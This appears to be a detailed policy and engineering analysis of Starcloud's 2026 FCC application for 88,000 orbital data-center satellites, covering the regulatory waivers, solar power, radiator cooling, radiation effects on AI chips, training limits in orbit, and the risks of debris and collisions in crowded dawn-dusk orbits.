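The objectors mostly dispute the idea that the rules protect only access to radio bands. In its *Comments on Starcloud’s Orbital Data Center Application* (2026), the Secure World Foundation argues that a constellation can limit other operators by filling the orbits they want, however little spectrum it needs. International coordination of satellites works mainly through their radio frequencies, so a system that relies on lasers partly escapes it. The foundation adds that a "lightly used" altitude has no established physical benchmark. Starcloud can therefore call its orbits lightly used without anyone being able to test the claim.

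The foundation wants the FCC to deny or defer all the waivers, including the one for the incomplete form, until Starcloud supplies enough technical detail to assess the risks of the full system. It also thinks the decision will set a precedent for other countries and companies planning constellations of this size, and points out that Starcloud has launched only one demonstration satellite.

The American Astronomical Society objects more strongly to waiving the milestones and the bond. It sees an unprecedented risk of dead satellites left in space and of orbital "squatting", in which a company claims orbits it does not use. It regards the bond as a way to ensure an operator can afford to dispose of its satellites properly.

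The society misunderstands the bond, which the Treasury collects if a company fails to build its system. The obligation ends when half the satellites are working, long before most of them need to come down. A company could get its bond released and then go bankrupt with 44,000 satellites in orbit, and keeping the bond requirement would not prevent that. The FCC deals with disposal through the debris plan in each license.

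The FCC's own words better support the concern about squatting. The FCC defines warehousing as holding on to rights to "spectrum and orbital resources", but Starcloud's argument covers only spectrum. In its 2026 order, the FCC kept a five-year deadline for geostationary satellites after several operators warned that companies could otherwise tie up orbital positions. The FCC therefore accepts that a company can block others by holding an orbital position, at least in geostationary orbit.

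It is less clear how far this reasoning extends to low orbits. One licensee can hold a position in geostationary orbit, but a low-orbit license does not stop others from applying for the same altitudes. Even if the satellites are unbuilt, another company may hesitate to invest in a shell where 88,000 of them have permission to fly, and regulators may have to allow for them when assessing later applications. How much harm this does depends on how seriously others take the plan and how long the permission lasts.

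Under Part 25, a low-orbit license generally runs for 15 years, but the term begins only when the operator reports that a satellite is in orbit and working as the license requires. If the FCC waived the milestones and set no deadline of its own, Starcloud could keep its permission for a very long time without launching anything. Annual regulatory fees would give it some reason to surrender an unused license.

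The milestones are nevertheless an awkward way to address concerns about crowded orbits, because they push a company to launch quickly. Starcloud would need 44,000 satellites in orbit within six years. If the satellites turned out to be unreliable, the company would have to choose between launching more of them and losing part of its license. The Secure World Foundation's other proposal, which fits its concerns better, is that the FCC first authorize a small number of satellites, require detailed reports and allow more only if the first ones meet clear performance targets. The FCC would then have to set deadlines for each phase, because launching 44,000 satellites in six years leaves little time for testing.

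### What became of the Space Modernization proposal

Starcloud supports its request by citing a proposal the FCC was considering when the company filed, *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2025). The FCC had adopted the proposal on 28 October 2025 and published it in December. It explained that it had received 295 applications for satellites in 2024, up from 124 in 2016, and that its decisions had become slow and unpredictable. It proposed to concentrate its reviews on harmful interference, efficient use of spectrum, safety in space and foreign ownership. This list gives the objectors some support because it treats safety as separate from interference.

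In its waiver requests, Starcloud quotes the FCC's remark that there is "little benefit to adding the cost of a bond" for systems that have no priority and are unlikely to block others. It also says the FCC had proposed to exempt systems outside a processing round from both the bond and the milestones. When Starcloud filed on 4 February 2026, the FCC had not yet adopted the proposal, and the public could reply to earlier comments until 18 February.

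The FCC's proposal was also less favorable to Starcloud than its waiver requests suggest. According to the FCC's later account, systems with 200 or more satellites would automatically have gone into a processing round if they used a band designated for such rounds, and the agency expected to designate heavily used bands such as the Ka-band. Starcloud wants 88,000 satellites and a backup link in the Ka-band. The FCC also proposed to require a bond from every low-orbit system of at least 200 satellites. Amazon Leo calculated that the initial bond for 15,000 satellites would be $135 million. At the same rate, Starcloud's would have been $792 million, about 160 times the maximum bond it was asking the FCC to waive. Starcloud also describes an exemption from milestones for low-orbit systems, whereas the FCC says it proposed longer milestones.

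Some commenters thought the proposal relaxed the milestones too much. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that favors light regulation and welcomed most of the plan, warned that longer deadlines would encourage speculative applications and the warehousing of spectrum. The satellite operator Viasat argued that companies would ask for more satellites than they could launch, and that others would have to plan around constellations that might never exist. Neither was writing about Starcloud, but its application is a good example of what they had in mind, because the company has flown one satellite and is applying for 88,000.

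The FCC answered that this was not a particular concern outside processing rounds, because operators there have no priority and are less likely to constrain others by holding on to spectrum. It did not discuss whether they might do so by holding on to orbits. In the final rules of July 2026, it dropped the threshold of 200 satellites and made processing rounds voluntary for everyone. A company that joins one must post a $10 million bond, which shrinks as the company launches satellites and reaches zero when 90 percent are in orbit. A company that stays out must still meet milestones, but on a slower timetable taken from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio use between countries.

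For a system of 88,000 satellites, the rules compare as follows:

| Requirement | Part 25 | Starcloud's request | Part 100, outside a processing round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing round | Normal procedure, unless waived | None | None, unless the company asks to join one |
| Milestones | 44,000 satellites in 6 years, 88,000 in 9 | None | 1 satellite in 7 years, 8,800 in 9, 44,000 in 12, 88,000 in 14 |
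| Surety bond | $1 million, rising to $5 million | None | None |

The FCC later accepted most of Starcloud's reasoning as a general rule. Under Part 100, a company also no longer needs a waiver to add information that the form does not accept.

Starcloud's application falls under the older rules, but a licensee can benefit from the new ones. Once Part 100 takes effect, the FCC will release existing licensees from their bonds if they were licensed outside a processing round, and Greenberg Traurig reports that those licensees will generally be able to switch to the slower milestones. Starcloud therefore needs the waiver of the processing round most, and it also has the best arguments for that waiver.

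That leaves the milestones as the main point in dispute. Starcloud argues that it should have none because it claims no priority. The FCC has now decided that systems of exactly this kind should have deadlines anyway, so that operators who build too slowly do not constrain others. It gave SpaceX the same slower timetable when it approved that company's system on 25 November 2026, and Starcloud will probably have to accept it too.

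The timetable would do little to prevent the squatting that the astronomers fear. Starcloud would need one working satellite within seven years of receiving its license, and 8,800 in orbit two years after that to keep its permission for the rest. Until the second deadline, it could hold permission for all 88,000 with only one satellite working.

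## Powering and cooling the satellites, and protecting their chips from radiation

Starcloud's application does not give the power of its satellites, but the company has since said it wants the full system to deliver 20 gigawatts of computing, as Dina (2026) reported in *Starcloud raised $250mn to buy rockets it cannot yet book*. Spread over 88,000 satellites, that is about 227 kilowatts each. This estimate is slightly above the 200 kilowatts that SiliconANGLE reported for Starcloud-3, perhaps because Starcloud expects later designs to be more powerful.

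On the ground, 227 kilowatts would run almost two racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A rack holds 72 chips and, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026), draws about 120 kilowatts. The satellite in this example would therefore carry about 136 chips. Starcloud-1 carried one, and the two Starcloud-2 satellites planned for 2027 will have 8 kilowatts of power each, according to Dina.

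### Solar panels

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts to each square meter that faces the Sun. If solar cells turn 25 percent of this into electricity, the array needs an area of

A = 227,000 / (1,361 × 0.25) ≈ 670 m²

The solar array would be a square with sides of about 26 meters, but its area depends on the cells. It would be about 840 m² with the white paper's assumptions about its cells, and about 560 m² at the 30 percent efficiency that van Berkel assumes.

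A working array has to be larger. The satellite needs some power for itself, to pump coolant, point its panels and run its lasers. Wiring and converters waste some more. Radiation also wears out the cells, so the array must start out too big if it is to deliver full power in its last year. Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives typical ranges for these losses: converters and wiring pass on 88 to 95 percent of the electricity, and an old array still produces 75 to 95 percent of its original output (Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*). With values of 92 and 85 percent, and 10 percent extra for the satellite's own needs, the area becomes

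670 × 1.10 / (0.92 × 0.85) ≈ 940 m²

That is almost four times the array of a Starlink V3 satellite, which van Berkel puts at 250 m².

For two to three months a year, a satellite at 600 km spends up to 21 minutes of each 97-minute orbit in the Earth's shadow. To keep running at full power, it would need about 88 kilowatt-hours from its batteries each time, roughly what a large electric car stores. The solar array would also have to recharge the batteries while in sunlight, which raises its area to about 1,230 m². Turyshev calculates 5,640 m² for one megawatt of computing, which scales to a similar 1,280 m² for this satellite.

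Batteries last longer if they never fully discharge, so the satellite would have to carry more capacity than it uses. Given Turyshev's ranges for battery performance, the batteries would weigh between half a ton and almost three tons, while the whole satellite is supposed to weigh only two or three tons. Starcloud could instead pause the chips while a satellite is in shadow and send their work to satellites in sunlight. This would reduce a year's computing by less than 6 percent and is probably the better choice.

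### Why a cold vacuum does not cool a computer

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. A server on the ground passes that heat to air or water, but space, though cold, is a vacuum and contains neither. A vacuum flask keeps coffee hot for the same reason. Sunlight adds more heat, warming a plain black plate that faces the Sun in Earth orbit to about 58°C even with no computer attached.

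The only lasting way for a satellite to lose heat is to radiate it as infrared light. The power that a surface gives off per square meter is

P/A = ε · σ · T⁴

Here ε is the emissivity, which measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴), and T is the surface's temperature in kelvins. The cold of deep space helps only because space radiates almost no heat back to the surface.

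A good radiator has an emissivity of about 0.9. At 300 K (27°C), each face of the panel gives off 413 watts per square meter, so the two faces together give off 827. At that rate, shedding 227 kilowatts takes 275 square meters of panel. At 330 K (57°C), the two faces give off 1,210 watts per square meter, and 188 square meters is enough.

These areas are too small because the radiator also absorbs heat. If one face pointed at the Sun, even a white coating that absorbed only a fifth of the light would take in 270 watts per square meter, a third of what the panel gives off at 300 K. Starcloud would therefore turn the radiator edge-on to the Sun. The Earth still warms it with infrared light and reflected sunlight. For a panel at 600 km that is also edge-on to the Earth, this heating comes to roughly 120 watts per square meter over both faces. The solar array and the body of the satellite also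 block part of the radiator's view of open space, here about 15 percent. Finally, the radiator has to shed heat from the satellite's other equipment as well as from the chips.

| Radiator area for the example satellite | At 300 K (27°C) | At 330 K (57°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Both faces radiating, nothing absorbed | 275 m² | 188 m² |
| After subtracting heat from the Sun and the Earth | 322 m² | 208 m² |
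| With 15 percent of the view blocked | 390 m² | 250 m² |
| With 10 percent more heat from the satellite itself | 429 m² | 275 m² |

Turyshev calculates that one megawatt requires 2,500 m² of radiating surface. A panel that radiates from both faces needs half that area, which scales to about 280 m² for 227 kilowatts. The table's figures are also consistent with the white paper's estimate that the radiator would be almost half the size of the solar array.

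### Hotter radiators and the limits of the chips

A hotter radiator can be smaller because the heat it emits per square meter rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Raising the temperature by 10 percent, from 300 to 330 K, increases that heat by 46 percent.

Heat flows only from hotter to colder things, so the chips must always be hotter than the radiator. The temperature drops through the chip's package, into the metal plate that cools it, along the coolant loop and across the radiator panel. Modern chips slow down automatically at about 83 to 85°C, and the coolant usually has to be 15 to 25 degrees cooler than the chip. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that is fairly optimistic about orbital data centers, concludes that the coolant can reach 40 to 60°C at most. A radiator at 57°C is near the top of this range. One at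 27°C would keep the chips well below their limit but would have to be more than 50% larger to shed the same heat.

Engineers can reduce the temperature difference between the chips and the radiator by pumping the coolant faster. A water loop carrying 250 kilowatts of heat has to move about 6 liters a second if the water's temperature changes by 10 degrees, and about 12 if it changes by 5. The power for the pumps grows faster than the flow, and it also ends up as heat.

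Van Berkel finds it plausible that satellites could shed 100 kilowatts of heat without pumps, but the calculation assumes a radiator at 370 K (97°C), based on a remark by Elon Musk that chips are designed for that temperature. Chips slow down at a lower temperature than that. A radiator at 330 K (57°C) would need almost 60 percent more area. The calculation also leaves out the heat the radiator absorbs and the temperature drop between chip and radiator.

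The sharper disagreement is about the radiators' weight. The International Space Station's radiators shed about 13 watts per kilogram, according to Forethought, so a satellite using this technology would need about 19 tons of radiators. Forethought expects thin carbon-fiber panels to shed about 175 watts per kilogram, which would reduce the weight to 1.4 tons. Part of the improvement comes from running the radiators warmer than the station's, which use very cold ammonia coolant. NASA's ground tests of carbon panels suggest about 90 watts per kilogram, but nobody has flown radiators of the kind Forethought describes at this scale. Large radiators also need protection against punctures from tiny debris. Turyshev recommends dividing them into sections that can fail separately, which adds valves, sensors and weight.

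Two proposals try to avoid large separate radiators. One, *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025), divides the computing into nodes of about 2 kilowatts, each with a 5 kg radiator of 2 by 3 meters. Water carries the heat and helps shield the electronics from radiation, and the electronics stay at about 80°C. Matching the example satellite would take 114 nodes, with 680 m² of radiators in total. The design allows ample radiator area, but its weight estimate is optimistic because it assumes that each kilogram of radiator can shed 400 watts.

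*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) goes further and spreads the chips across the back of the solar array, which also serves as the radiator, so the cooling needs no moving parts. All the sunlight the panel absorbs leaves it as heat, whether or not it powers a chip first, so the panel settles at about the temperature of the black plate, 58°C. Modern chips can tolerate that if they sit close to the panel. However, chips that would share a rack on the ground would be scattered over hundreds of square meters, with longer connections between them.

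None of this makes cooling impossible, and the radiators would need much less area than the solar array. But the weight of Starcloud's satellites depends on radiators that do not yet exist.

### What radiation does to chips

A satellite at 600 to 850 km flies through protons trapped by the Earth's magnetic field and particles from the Sun and from beyond the solar system. These particles harm chips in two ways. Over months and years, they build up electric charge in a chip's insulating layers until its circuits no longer switch properly. Engineers measure this damage by the dose, the energy the material has absorbed, in rads.

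A single particle can also instantly flip a bit in memory, changing a 0 to a 1, or corrupt a calculation. Some strikes freeze the chip until it is restarted, and a few destroy it. Memory with error-correcting codes stores extra bits, which it uses to detect and correct most flips. The most troublesome faults are those in which the chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error.

Van Berkel rules out using the radiation-hardened chips found in traditional satellites for AI because they are expensive and several generations behind. Starcloud therefore depends on ordinary chips withstanding more radiation than their makers needed them to.

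The best public evidence on how AI chips tolerate radiation comes from Google's Project Suncatcher. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) describe exposing Google's Trillium AI chips to a 67 MeV proton beam at the University of California, Davis, while the chips ran memory tests, calculations and a complete AI model. They expect a chip behind 10 mm of aluminum in a sun-synchronous low Earth orbit to receive about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission.

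The chips tolerated gradual radiation damage well. Their high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor, began to behave irregularly after 2,000 rad, almost three times the expected dose. Everything else kept working up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose in the test, although only one chip received that much.

Sudden errors were more common. The chips produced one silent error for about every 17 rad, or nearly nine per chip per year in orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that a chip giving one answer a second would fail once per three million answers. They consider this rate probably acceptable for answering queries but leave open how it would affect training. If Nvidia's chips behaved the same way, the 136 chips of the example satellite would make about three silent errors a day.

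The memory also had errors that its error-correcting codes could detect but not repair, about one for every 44 rad. In orbit, that would be 3.4 per chip per year. Forethought estimates 0.01 to 0.1 such errors a year and expects radiation to be a minor problem. Google's measurement implies a rate at least 30 times higher, so Forethought's optimism on this point looks unfounded.

The results also depend heavily on shielding. Turyshev estimates a dose of about 5,000 rad over five years for a dawn-dusk orbit at 600 km behind 3.5 mm of aluminum. This is more than six times Google's estimate for the thicker shield, and more than twice the dose at which the memory became irregular. At 1,200 km, Turyshev's range is 12,000 to 20,000 rad, so satellites near the top of Starcloud's altitude range would probably fare worse than those at the bottom. A 10 mm layer of aluminum weighs 27 kg per square meter,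 which is practical around a compact rack but would be very heavy for chips spread across a solar array.

### New tests and Nvidia's hardware for orbit

*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) describes a small, unprotected AI accelerator that classified images while exposed to a proton beam. It sometimes became unavailable and sometimes gave corrupted results without warning. In one type of failure, the program kept running while the system log, a limited memory test and the power readings showed nothing wrong. All nine faults in this test series began while a wide beam was also hitting the memory and other parts of the board, and none began while a narrower beam was centered on the main chip, so testing the AI chip alone may miss some of the danger.

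*Learning in Orbit* (2026) reports tests of four solid-state drives that The Aerospace Corporation, a US research organization, ran in August 2022. Drives from one manufacturer froze about a tenth as often as the others, one of which failed permanently. At 500 km, the best drive would freeze about once every two years, and restoring it means switching its host computer off and on. For Starcloud, choosing and testing every component may matter as much as choosing the AI chip.

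Software can catch many of these faults. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends several layers of protection: using error-correcting memory, duplicating critical calculations, saving progress regularly and checking that results are plausible. It recommends hardened chips only for functions that must never fail, and ordinary chips for the rest. Each layer uses some computing power or memory that could otherwise serve customers.

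Starcloud is also getting help from its investor Nvidia, which announced the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module in March 2026. Forethought describes the module as a dedicated platform for AI chips in space. Starcloud is helping to engineer it, according to the blog post *Data Centers in Space* (Rising, 2026), and Dina reports that part of Starcloud's latest funding will pay for engineering work with Nvidia. Rising adds that the module should survive radiation and use radiators for cooling. Neither Forethought nor Rising gives its weight, its power or any radiation results, so the module does not yet help settle whether the example satellite would work.

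More is public about Kyber Galaxy, a system that Nvidia announced on 1 December 2026 with SpaceX, Starcloud's competitor. It is a modified version of Nvidia's newest rack, with 72 Rubin chips for AI and 36 ordinary processors, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). Nvidia wants it to have a third of the ground version's weight and volume. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) treats this as a target and points out that a smaller box doesn't reduce the heat. Tangermann (2026) writes in *Nvidia Would Rather Blast Its GPUs Into Space* that the system has liquid cooling and radiators that unfold in orbit. Launch is planned for 2027, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth*. The system should provide the first real test of a full rack in orbit.

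### Answering queries and training models

Separate satellites are well suited to inference, which means running a trained model to answer queries, because each satellite can handle a query alone. Van Berkel estimates that a handful of racks can serve a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns, and expects that a single satellite will soon be enough. Starcloud's planned satellites would have an advantage, with more than twice the 100 kilowatts in van Berkel's example.

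The dawn-dusk orbit adds some delay, because a user near the equator at noon is about a quarter of the way around the Earth from the nearest satellite. A signal takes roughly 75 milliseconds to get there and back. The delay hardly matters for a chatbot, but it rules out some uses that need an instant response.

Text is also easy to send. Turyshev calculates that, for each kilowatt-hour its chips use, a 100-kilowatt satellite with one fast laser link to the ground could exchange at most 148 gigabytes, and a 227-kilowatt satellite about 65 gigabytes. Text answers that each took one watt-hour and 10 kilobytes would need only 0.01 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour. Work that constantly moves large files to and from the ground could reach the limit.

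Training a large model is much harder, because thousands of chips have to work as one machine. Usually, each rack holds a copy of the model, processes a different batch of text, and calculates how the parameters should change. All the racks must then exchange and average these changes before the next step, or their copies would diverge.

Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each by how much data can cross from one half of the system to the other. The racks, connected by a dense network of cables, can move 28,800 terabytes a second. Satellites in a flat grid, each linked by laser to four neighbors, can move 2.25 terabytes a second, and satellites in a three-dimensional block, each linked to six, can move 10. The satellite figures assume lasers like Starlink's, which carry 100 gigabits a second.

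For a trillion-parameter model and a batch of a million tokens (pieces of words), each byte that crosses the middle supports about 500,000 calculations. The three-dimensional block could then do 5 × 10¹⁸ useful calculations a second, compared with 400 times as many, 2 × 10²¹, on the ground. Van Berkel cautiously puts the extra cost of training in orbit at "100+ times" and calls the model behind these estimates crude. Larger batches would narrow the gap, because the satellites would exchange corrections less often for the same amount of text.

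Faster laser links would help more. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues propose links of about 10 terabits a second, a hundred times faster than Starlink's. In van Berkel's model, such links would bring the three-dimensional block to about a quarter of the ground system's speed, not counting delays along the many hops. The links work only over short distances, because a laser beam spreads out as it travels and the receiver catches less of its light. Google would therefore fly 81 satellites in a cluster 2 km across, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. Its engineers have sent 800 gigabits a second in each direction on a laboratory bench.

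Starcloud does not say in its narrative whether any of its satellites would fly in such clusters. With the design it submitted to the FCC, it can serve models and perhaps train smaller ones within one satellite, but it has not shown how it could train the largest ones.

Radiation widens the gap. At the rate Google measured, uncorrectable memory errors would interrupt a training run on 10,000 chips about four times an hour. Meta's run on 16,384 chips on the ground had one hardware failure every three hours, according to Forethought. After each interruption, the chips must return to the last saved state and redo the work since then. If this took seven minutes each time, the run would lose almost half its time. A satellite that answers queries can restart the affected chip while others take over its work, and the user may notice only a short delay.

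### When a chip fails for good

In a data center on the ground, a technician replaces a failed chip within hours or days. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider this impractical in space and suggest carrying spare chips.

Forethought uses Meta's record to estimate that 9 percent of chips fail each year. The example satellite would lose 12 of its 136 chips in the first year and 51, or 38 percent, over five years. Across all 88,000 satellites, about a million chips would fail each year. The rate could be lower in orbit, where there is no dust or humidity, or higher because of radiation and the stress of launch.

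Forethought adds 38 percent to the cost of everything except the chips, because panels and radiators go unused when the chips they serve fail. This is probably too pessimistic, because a satellite loses 38 percent of its chips only by the end of its five years, and the average loss over that period is 20 percent. Starcloud would need about 25 percent more satellites to make up for the lost computing. It could also use the spare power to run the surviving chips faster.

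The alternative is to use robots for maintenance. In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) calculates that robots would have to carry out about 400 operations a year to maintain a one-megawatt cluster of ten satellites with replaceable 5-kilowatt cartridges. Of these, 70 would deal with failed or worn-out parts, and the rest would replace aging equipment on schedule. The work would take them 560 to 700 hours a year. At the same rates, 20 gigawatts of satellites would need eight million operations a year and at least 1,300 robots working around the clock.

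Starcloud can avoid most of these operations by replacing each satellite, after its expected working life of five years, with one that carries newer chips. But parts would still fail during those five years. At Turyshev's rate, a 227-kilowatt satellite would need about 16 repairs a year. Nobody would make those repairs, so its pumps, converters and connections need backups as well as its chips. Some faults will disable a whole satellite. Turyshev suggests aiming to keep such losses to 1 to 3 percent a year, which would still mean losing 880 to 2,640 satellites a year in a system of 88,000.

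## April 2026: the dispute over collisions, debris and disposal

In a debris report attached to its application, Starcloud explains how it would avoid collisions and remove its satellites from orbit. The Secure World Foundation argued in its April comments that the FCC's debris rules set limits for a single satellite, and that 88,000 satellites could each meet those limits and still cause serious harm together. It did not accuse Starcloud of breaking the rules.

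### Starcloud's commitments

Starcloud plans to release its satellites below their working altitude and test them there. A satellite that failed these tests would soon fall, because the air is denser lower down. The others would climb to their working orbits between 600 and 850 km. Each satellite would have triple-redundant propulsion, so it could still steer if one unit broke down.

If tracking data showed a collision risk above 1 in 100,000, the Starcloud satellite would move to reduce the risk to 1 in a million or less. That threshold is one-tenth of the 1 in 10,000 at which NASA recommends acting. Starcloud would also publish its satellites' positions and planned maneuvers, and would move its own satellite if the other satellite's operator did not cooperate.

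At the end of its working life, each satellite would use its remaining propellant to descend until it burned up. Starcloud promises that this will succeed at least 99 percent of the time and aims for more than 99.9 percent. The FCC requires 90 percent and asks large systems to aim for 99 percent.

According to the debris report, the batteries would be small and power only the satellite's essential systems, so the chips would have to stop whenever the satellite passed through the Earth's shadow. Small batteries also hold little energy that could cause an explosion. Starcloud says in the report that its satellites will not fly close to one another under this license, which rules out tight clusters like those Google proposes for training large models.

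Starcloud gives few calculations to support these commitments. It says NASA's debris software has already shown that the satellites meet the limits on collisions and falling debris, but elsewhere in the report it says it "will assess" both. The FCC also asks on its form which other satellites use or are planned for the same orbits, and Starcloud names none.

### Dead satellites, re-entry and a leaking liquid

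Starcloud estimates that a satellite that lost propulsion at 850 km would take 16.2 years to fall out of orbit. The FCC's disposal rule sets a limit of five years. Starcloud replies that 16.2 years is within NASA's 25-year limit and that drag is only a backup for satellites that fail. Starcloud's reading of the FCC rule is reasonable, because the rule applies to the planned method of disposal and allows for some failures, but the failed satellites would still be a hazard.

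If 1 percent of the 17,600 satellites retiring each year failed to come down, 176 more dead satellites would be left in orbit each year. If all of these were at 850 km, the number in orbit would eventually level off at about 2,850. Meeting the 99.9 percent disposal target would reduce that to about 285.

The number would be much smaller at lower altitudes. Scaling Starcloud's estimate by typical air densities suggests the same satellite would fall from 750 km within about five years, and from 600 km within about one. Limiting the satellites to roughly 750 km would therefore remove most of this problem, though they would need more propellant to stay up and would spend slightly more time in shadow.

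Starcloud contradicts itself about how its satellites would come down. In the narrative, it promises "controlled atmospheric re-entry", in which the operator chooses where any surviving pieces land, usually an empty stretch of ocean. In the debris report, it plans on uncontrolled re-entry and says only that it would attempt a controlled one. Pieces from an uncontrolled re-entry could land almost anywhere, because the satellites' orbits pass over nearly the whole Earth.

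The difference would matter little to people on the ground if the satellites burned up as completely as Starcloud says they will. The company promises that no piece will land with more than 15 joules of energy, about that of a 1.5 kg weight dropped from one meter, but it has not yet done the full assessment.

Starcloud also says it will remove all stored energy once a satellite reaches its disposal orbit. This prevents explosions, but it leaves the satellite unable to avoid other objects for the rest of its descent. Starcloud does not give the altitude of the disposal orbit. About 48 satellites a day would have to descend past the International Space Station and China's space station, which both orbit at around 400 km. Starcloud says it will coordinate these passages with NASA and the Chinese space agency.

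Starcloud writes in the report that its satellites "will contain liquids that if released will persist in droplet form." A droplet moving at orbital speed can damage another spacecraft, so the FCC asks applicants to identify any such liquid, say how long it would stay in orbit and explain how they would contain it, but Starcloud does none of this.

The rest of the report offers a partial explanation. The propellant is "water based", and water released into a vacuum boils and freezes, after which sunlight gradually evaporates the ice. The cooling system is a more likely source. It circulates an unnamed liquid at less than two atmospheres. If this liquid does not evaporate, a punctured radiator could release a stream of lasting droplets. Starcloud may also simply have left out the word "not". The FCC could settle the matter by asking Starcloud to name the coolant.

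### The limits multiplied by 88,000

The Secure World Foundation argues that small risks "compound quickly" across tens of thousands of satellites. If every Starcloud satellite only just met the limits, the expected totals for one five-year generation would be:

| Standard for one satellite | Expected total for 88,000 |
|---|---|
| 99 percent chance of successful disposal | 880 failed disposals |
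| 99.9 percent chance of successful disposal | 88 failed disposals |
| 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a large object | 88 collisions |
| 1 in 100 chance that small debris prevents disposal | 880 satellites stranded |
| 1 in 10,000 risk of a casualty from falling debris | 8.8 casualties |

Over a 15-year license, Starcloud would need three generations of satellites, which would triple these totals. Nobody expects every satellite to be exactly at the limit, but the foundation is using the figures to show how much harm the rules would permit.

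Starcloud's limit on the risk from small debris is also too loose to guarantee its disposal target. Starcloud promises only that the chance of small debris disabling a satellite and preventing its disposal will be below 1 in 100. To dispose of more than 99.9 percent of its satellites, it would have to keep that chance below 1 in 1,000, even if nothing else went wrong.

### What collision avoidance depends on

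Satellites that can maneuver should stay far below these limits. The FCC's form lets applicants count the risk of hitting a large object as zero for as long as a satellite can avoid collisions effectively, and Starcloud relies on this.

Its own figures show how much maneuvering could help. If each satellite had to maneuver ten times a year and each maneuver left a collision risk of 1 in a million, the expected number of collisions across the whole system would be 0.88 a year, or 4.4 in five years, instead of 88. The real risk after a maneuver might be lower, but this estimate leaves out all the close approaches whose risk is below Starcloud's threshold for maneuvering.

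Satellites can avoid only debris that has been tracked, and tracking networks follow mainly objects larger than 10 cm. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) estimates that low Earth orbit contains more than a million pieces between 1 and 10 cm. Debris circling above the equator would hit a satellite in a near-polar orbit at about 10 km per second, fast enough for a piece a few centimeters wide to wreck a computing module.

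Starcloud would also depend on other companies to avoid collisions. It names Stargaze, a system run by its competitor SpaceX, as one possible source of tracking data. Starcloud's satellites would plan their maneuvers automatically, so they would need fewer commands from the ground. But if two automated satellites from different companies approach each other, each needs data on the other's planned maneuver, or both may move into the same place.

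NASA warned the FCC that Starcloud's lasers could "cause loss of star tracker lock" on other spacecraft, according to *To ODC or not to ODC*, an article by Christensen and Shi (2026) for the Secure World Foundation. A star tracker is a camera that a spacecraft uses to work out which way it is pointing.

The most serious danger is an event that disables many satellites at once, such as a software error or a severe solar storm. *An Orbital House of Cards* (2025) points out that many simulations of collision risk assume perfect avoidance. It proposes a measure called the CRASH Clock, which estimates how soon a dangerous close approach would occur if all operators stopped managing their satellites. *Rings in the Sky* (Boley, Lawler and Rein, 2026) puts the current value at less than three days. Adding 88,000 satellites would leave even less time to recover from a widespread failure.

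### Why dawn-dusk orbits crowd

The orbital planes of data-center satellites have to stay near the line between day and night, while communications constellations usually spread theirs around the Earth. *Towards Genuine Coexistence* (2026) calculates that planes within 15 degrees of the day-night line cover about a sixth of the sphere. One shell in this region would hold about 41,000 satellites spaced 50 km apart. Starlink's present shells are about a tenth as dense.

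By this measure, the five 50 km shells in Starcloud's range could hold some 205,000 satellites, more than twice as many as Starcloud wants. But it would not have them to itself. These are the main competing plans, mostly as Christensen and Shi list them, with SpaceX's figures from Boley and colleagues:

| Company | Satellites in sun-synchronous orbits | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | about 600,000 of its million | 565–1,002 km |
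| Starcloud | 88,000 | 600–850 km |
| Blue Origin | 51,600 | 500–1,800 km |
| Cowboy Space | 20,000 | 700–1,000 km |
| Google | 81 | about 650 km |

SpaceX does not give a crossing time in its application, but *Eclipse-minimising sun-synchronous orbits in a mean-Sun rotating frame* (2026) assumes the company's satellites would use dawn-dusk orbits, because no other choice would fit their purpose. If SpaceX spread its satellites evenly across their planned altitudes, about 340,000 would fly in Starcloud's altitude range. Together, the two companies would have more than twice the 205,000 satellites that fit there at 50 km spacing. That spacing is a cautious assumption, however, and satellites following each other around the same ring can fly closer together.

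The danger is greatest where the rings cross. Every orbital plane passes through the center of the Earth, so two circular orbits at the same altitude cross at two points unless they lie in the same plane. If satellites in two sun-synchronous orbits travel in the same direction, the orbits cross at the highest latitudes the satellites reach, about 82 degrees north and south. A satellite crosses each neighboring ring twice per orbit, or almost 30 times a day. If the planes are 10 degrees apart, the satellites' relative speed at the crossings is about 1.3 km per second.

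Satellites could meet at much higher speeds if companies fly them in opposite directions. A dawn-dusk satellite can cross the equator northbound at either 6 a.m. or 6 p.m. Boley and colleagues infer that SpaceX and Blue Origin would use both directions, at alternating altitudes so that their own rings do not intersect. If one of those rings shared an altitude with a Starcloud ring going the other way, the satellites would meet almost head-on above the equator, at about 15 km per second.

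Starcloud could keep its own satellites apart by giving each ring its own altitude. With rings 1 km apart, its altitude range would hold 250 rings, each with 352 satellites about 127 km apart. This would work only if every satellite held its altitude closely and the other companies agreed on who flew where. It would also not help while satellites were climbing or descending through other rings. Based on Starlink's practice, Boley and colleagues estimate that about 7 percent of a constellation would be in transit at any time, or roughly 6,000 of Starcloud's satellites.

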